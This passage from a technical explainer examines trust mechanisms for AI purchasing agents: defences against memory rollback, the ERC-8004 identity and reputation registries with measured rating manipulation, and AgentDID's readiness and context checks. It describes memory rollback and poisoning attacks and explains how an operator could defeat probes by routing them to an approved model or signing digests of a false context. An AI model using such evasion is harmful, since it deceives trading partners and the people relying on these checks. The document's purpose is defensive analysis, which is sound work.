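A memory can also mislead an agent because it is out of date, as in a rollback attack, where someone replaces the current memory with an older copy. Suppose the purchasing agent notes in April that a firm owned by the purchasing manager's friend delivered faulty pumps, and in May the manager replaces the agent's memory with a backup from March. Every entry in the backup has a valid signature, and the company did publish its Merkle root.

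A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal that an old backup has been restored. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. At every save, the software combines a digest of the whole state with the counter's value and signs the result. If the backup carries the number 41 and the counter is at 57, the software rejects it. Early versions of Intel's trusted hardware included such counters, but most newer trusted execution environments need a separate chip or service to provide one.

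*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), a private memory system for personal assistants, keeps the counter on the user's own devices. If the provider stored it, the provider could restore the counter's old value along with the old memory. For the same reason, a counter in the manufacturer's own storage would not convince the pump supplier.

Anchored log heads can also reveal that a copy of the memory is out of date. If the ledger holds the memory's root for epoch 57, a copy that ends at epoch 41 is old. The agent's software should check the copy against the latest root on the ledger before loading it, using a current view of the blockchain. Each order's log record should also include the memory's root at the time of the order, so that the supplier's expert can check in June which memory the agent used.

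A mismatch does not prove an attack because, as *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out, software restarting after a crash cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary loss of recent data. If a crash loses recent updates, Kaviani and colleagues' system stops using that memory. Counters also don't necessarily prevent someone from running two copies of a program at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 20% of 72 designs for Intel's hardware were vulnerable to this, including some with counters.

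Sometimes a company has a good reason to restore an earlier version of an agent's memory, such as to remove a poisoned note. Burke and colleagues allow authorised rollbacks and record each one as a new event, with the person responsible and the reason. Few agent systems seem to offer anything similar. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Marking a note as revoked is not always enough either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that some memory stores keep returning records they have marked this way.

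Restoring an agent's saved state can also make it repeat what it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a restored agent may write a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the receiving server then treats as new. If the manufacturer restored its agent to a point just before the pump order, the agent could order another 4,000. The paper proposes recording irreversible actions and reusing their recorded results after a restore. The manufacturer could use its action log for this if the ordering software checked the log before sending anything, and if the company didn't roll the log back too.

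## On-chain identities and registries for agents

Many of the checks above work only if the supplier knows which key or blockchain address belongs to the manufacturer's agent. Some developers want to publish this information on a blockchain too, along with ratings from the agent's earlier trading partners, so that firms with no shared history can look up each other's agents. The largest attempt so far, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a draft Ethereum standard with three registries, each a smart contract, for identities, ratings and the results of independent checks.

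### What an identity binds

Registering an agent takes a single transaction, according to Quicknode (2026). The Identity Registry creates a numbered token, which is a unique entry with one owner, and attaches three things to it:

- the owner's address, so that whoever holds the matching private key controls the entry
- an address for payments to the agent
- a link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it

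The owner can edit the file, change the link, appoint other people to manage the entry, or sell the token. If the file is on an ordinary web server that goes offline, the token still exists but nobody can read the description.

The registry doesn't check names, so a fraudster could register an agent under the manufacturer's name. The 2025 draft left users to confirm that an agent's web domain was genuine. The supplier should therefore get the agent's number from the manufacturer's website or a signed contract.

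An identity also doesn't show how much the agent may spend. A developer on the *ERC-8004* discussion thread limits spending with separate software that the agent cannot bypass. Another contributor announced ERC-8226, a draft standard that would record an agent's spending cap and expiry date on the blockchain. It is meant for trades in regulated tokens. A similar record showing a $25,000 cap would have let the pump supplier see in March that an order worth $208,000 exceeded the agent's authority.

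The registry entry does not commit the owner to a particular model, system prompt, program or memory. A later version of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

### The same identity with a different model

Suppose the purchasing agent is number 4,812 in the registry, and 60 suppliers have given it an average score of 96 out of 100 for accurate orders. In February the manufacturer replaces the agent's 70-billion-parameter model with a much smaller one to save money, and the new model sometimes adds a zero to a quantity. The agent keeps the same web address and key, and the swap requires no transaction, so nothing on the blockchain changes. In March the pump supplier looks up the agent, sees the score of 96, and accepts an order for 4,000 pumps that should have been for 400.

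The ratings also transfer with the token. If the manufacturer sold it, the buyer would get the 96 and could connect any software it liked. A developer on the *ERC-8004* thread objected that an agent may not behave the same way after a sale. But the transfer leaves a public record, so a careful supplier could ignore any ratings from before it.

The registry lets owners add extra data, so the manufacturer could include a digest of its model manifest and system prompt. If either changed, the manufacturer would have to update the entry, leaving a dated record, or let the entry become false. But the supplier still couldn't tell from the digest which model had produced a given answer.

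### Ratings and validation results

Anyone except an agent's owner and appointed managers can rate the agent in the Reputation Registry. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to supporting evidence. Reviewers can withdraw a rating but not delete it. The specification on Ethereum's website limits the number to between 0 and 100 and requires each reviewer to have the agent's signed permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the registries on three blockchains, found that the contracts in use have neither rule.

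The Validation Registry is meant to hold stronger evidence about individual jobs:

1. The agent's owner chooses a validator and submits a link to the job's inputs and outputs, with a digest of them.
2. The validator repeats the computation, or checks a hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The validator posts a result from 0 to 100, and can add a link to its evidence.
4. Other smart contracts read the result. On the *ERC-8004* thread, a contributor suggests using it to release a buyer's deposit once the work passes.

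The owner chooses both the job and the validator, so the manufacturer could submit only its best work to a friendly validator. A validator can also post a second result for the same job. A good result doesn't cover the next job, which a different model might do. The supplier would need to know who the validator was and how it had checked the work.

Some checks also require too much computation for a smart contract. A developer on the *ERC-8004* thread warns that verifying a TEE attestation can easily exceed the blockchain's gas limit, and recommends checking attestations in batches elsewhere. The blockchain would then record only the validator's claim that an attestation was valid. Another group has connected a dispute game to the registry's interface on a test network. The game allows at least 24 hours for challenges.

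The Validation Registry does not seem to have been deployed on a main network yet. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it on test networks only, while a working group worked out how to handle TEE attestations. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May. In June the standard's official list gained another blockchain, but 0G Labs (2026), which runs that chain, names only the identity and reputation contracts. According to the documentation in *erc 8004 contracts*, a revised specification for the validation part is due "later this year". A separate proposal on Ethereum's standards site would add five kinds of verification and give each registered agent a risk score.

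### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the linked files and examined transaction fees and payments made through x402, a system for small automatic payments. The three chains had 173,473 registered agents:

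| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
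| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median cost of faking a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Many registrations are copies. One description of a trading agent, with small variations, accounts for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Mass registration can be innocent, since some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users.

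The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live service, but the researchers counted services listed in the files, whether or not they worked. The share of working agents could be much lower. ASPERN's monitoring page *Where anyone was rated* reports that only 369 of the 2,520 agent hosts contacted on 2 December 2026 responded successfully. By then the standard had about 2.36 million registrations across all Ethereum-type chains.

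### One rating is enough

The contract can average an agent's ratings, but it allows values far outside any normal scale. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker submits one rating with this value:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The costs in the table are transaction fees for one rating, which was enough to move the median agent's score past 90. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

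Even honest ratings are hard to compare, because some reviewers used the number for a score out of 5, others for a score out of 100, and others for revenue in dollars. Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Among ratings whose evidence files the researchers could open, at least 95% on each chain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A claimed proof of payment is weak evidence, because the contract doesn't check it.

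The specification warns about fake reviewers and lets users count only the reviewers they choose, rather than treating the plain average as trustworthy. This would work for a supplier that knew some of the agent's other trading partners. The registry would be most useful to a supplier that knew none of them, but that supplier would have to rely on someone else's list of honest reviewers.

### How sure is the coordination?

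A new blockchain account needs coins to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent coins to each reviewer, who had funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across chains. Shared funding is a reasonable sign that one person controls several accounts, but it doesn't prove it.

Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may send coins to many customers from the same account. Two strangers who used the same exchange could look as if they were working together. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no filter for exchanges' ordinary accounts. The shares of reviewers flagged are best read as estimates of shared funding, and some of those reviewers are probably independent.

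The behaviour of the larger groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions. The funding rule can flag innocent people, and it can also miss groups like the one on Base because it leaves out smart contracts.

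Coordinated ratings can also lower an agent's score. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 7 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 10 on BNB Smart Chain and 9 on Base. Some groups may have been attacking rivals, and others may have been running automatic tests from several accounts.

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after feedback, but they don't report what the proposers told them. They recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, ratings tied to verified payments, and costs that rise with a reviewer's influence. ASPERN's figures suggest ratings are still concentrated. Ten addresses wrote 34% of the 912,753 ratings it read, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

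### AgentDID's checks at the moment of contact

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to check an agent's condition just before another agent interacts with it. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, an identity whose public keys anyone can look up through a blockchain. One key manages the identity and a second signs the agent's everyday messages. The agent also carries credentials, which are signed statements from issuers about its model, tools or test results.

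An issuer can test whether an agent runs the claimed model by sending it a new prompt and looking for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some models put into their text. Finding the watermark supports the claim at the time of the test, provided the agent didn't forward the prompt to another model. The credential stays the same if the owner later replaces the model, so Xu and colleagues add two checks at the time of contact.

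The first is a readiness probe. In their example, the pump supplier's agent would send a fresh piece of text and ask the purchasing agent to:

1. summarise the text
2. get today's date with one tool
3. compute the text's SHA-256 digest with another tool

The supplier's agent recomputes the digest, and a second language model judges whether the written reply matches the tools' results. A correct answer within the time limit shows the service is online and can follow instructions and use tools. A slow answer may mean the service is overloaded.

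The second, a context-consistency check, tests whether both agents have the same record of their conversation. Each agent puts the messages into canonical form and hashes them. The purchasing agent signs its digest and sends it to the supplier's agent, which compares it with its own digest. If the purchasing agent had restarted and lost the message that changed the quantity from 4,000 to 400, the digests would differ.

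In tests on Ethereum's Sepolia network, a full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. Looking up identities took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the probe took about as long because of the language model. The context check took less than a second. Registering an identity took 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025, or about half a cent at the late-2026 prices used for anchoring. Fifty pairs is a small test for a system meant for millions of agents, and the researchers report no experiments with dishonest agents.

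### Why passing a challenge doesn't prove state

Many models could pass the probe. A model that the manufacturer had retrained to favour a friend's firm could still summarise a paragraph and call a hashing tool. The probe also follows a standard template, so a dishonest operator could recognise it, send it to the approved model and use a cheaper model for the orders. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent cannot fake readiness, but they define readiness as the behaviour the probe observes, so the proof doesn't cover the weights, the system prompt or the agent's private memory.

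The context check has a similar gap, because a dishonest agent can sign any digest with its own key. The proof wrongly assumes that the agent would have to forge a signature to send a digest that didn't come from its real context. The agent could hash an accurate copy of the conversation while giving its model a different version, or add a poisoned note that the supplier never sees. The check is good at finding accidental loss, because an agent that has lost the messages cannot compute the right digest.

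The manufacturer could also change the model between the probe and the order. Repeating the probe before each large order would shorten that gap, but the agent could still pass every time with the wrong model. Remote attestation gives much stronger evidence than either check because its reply depends on the software the machine has loaded.
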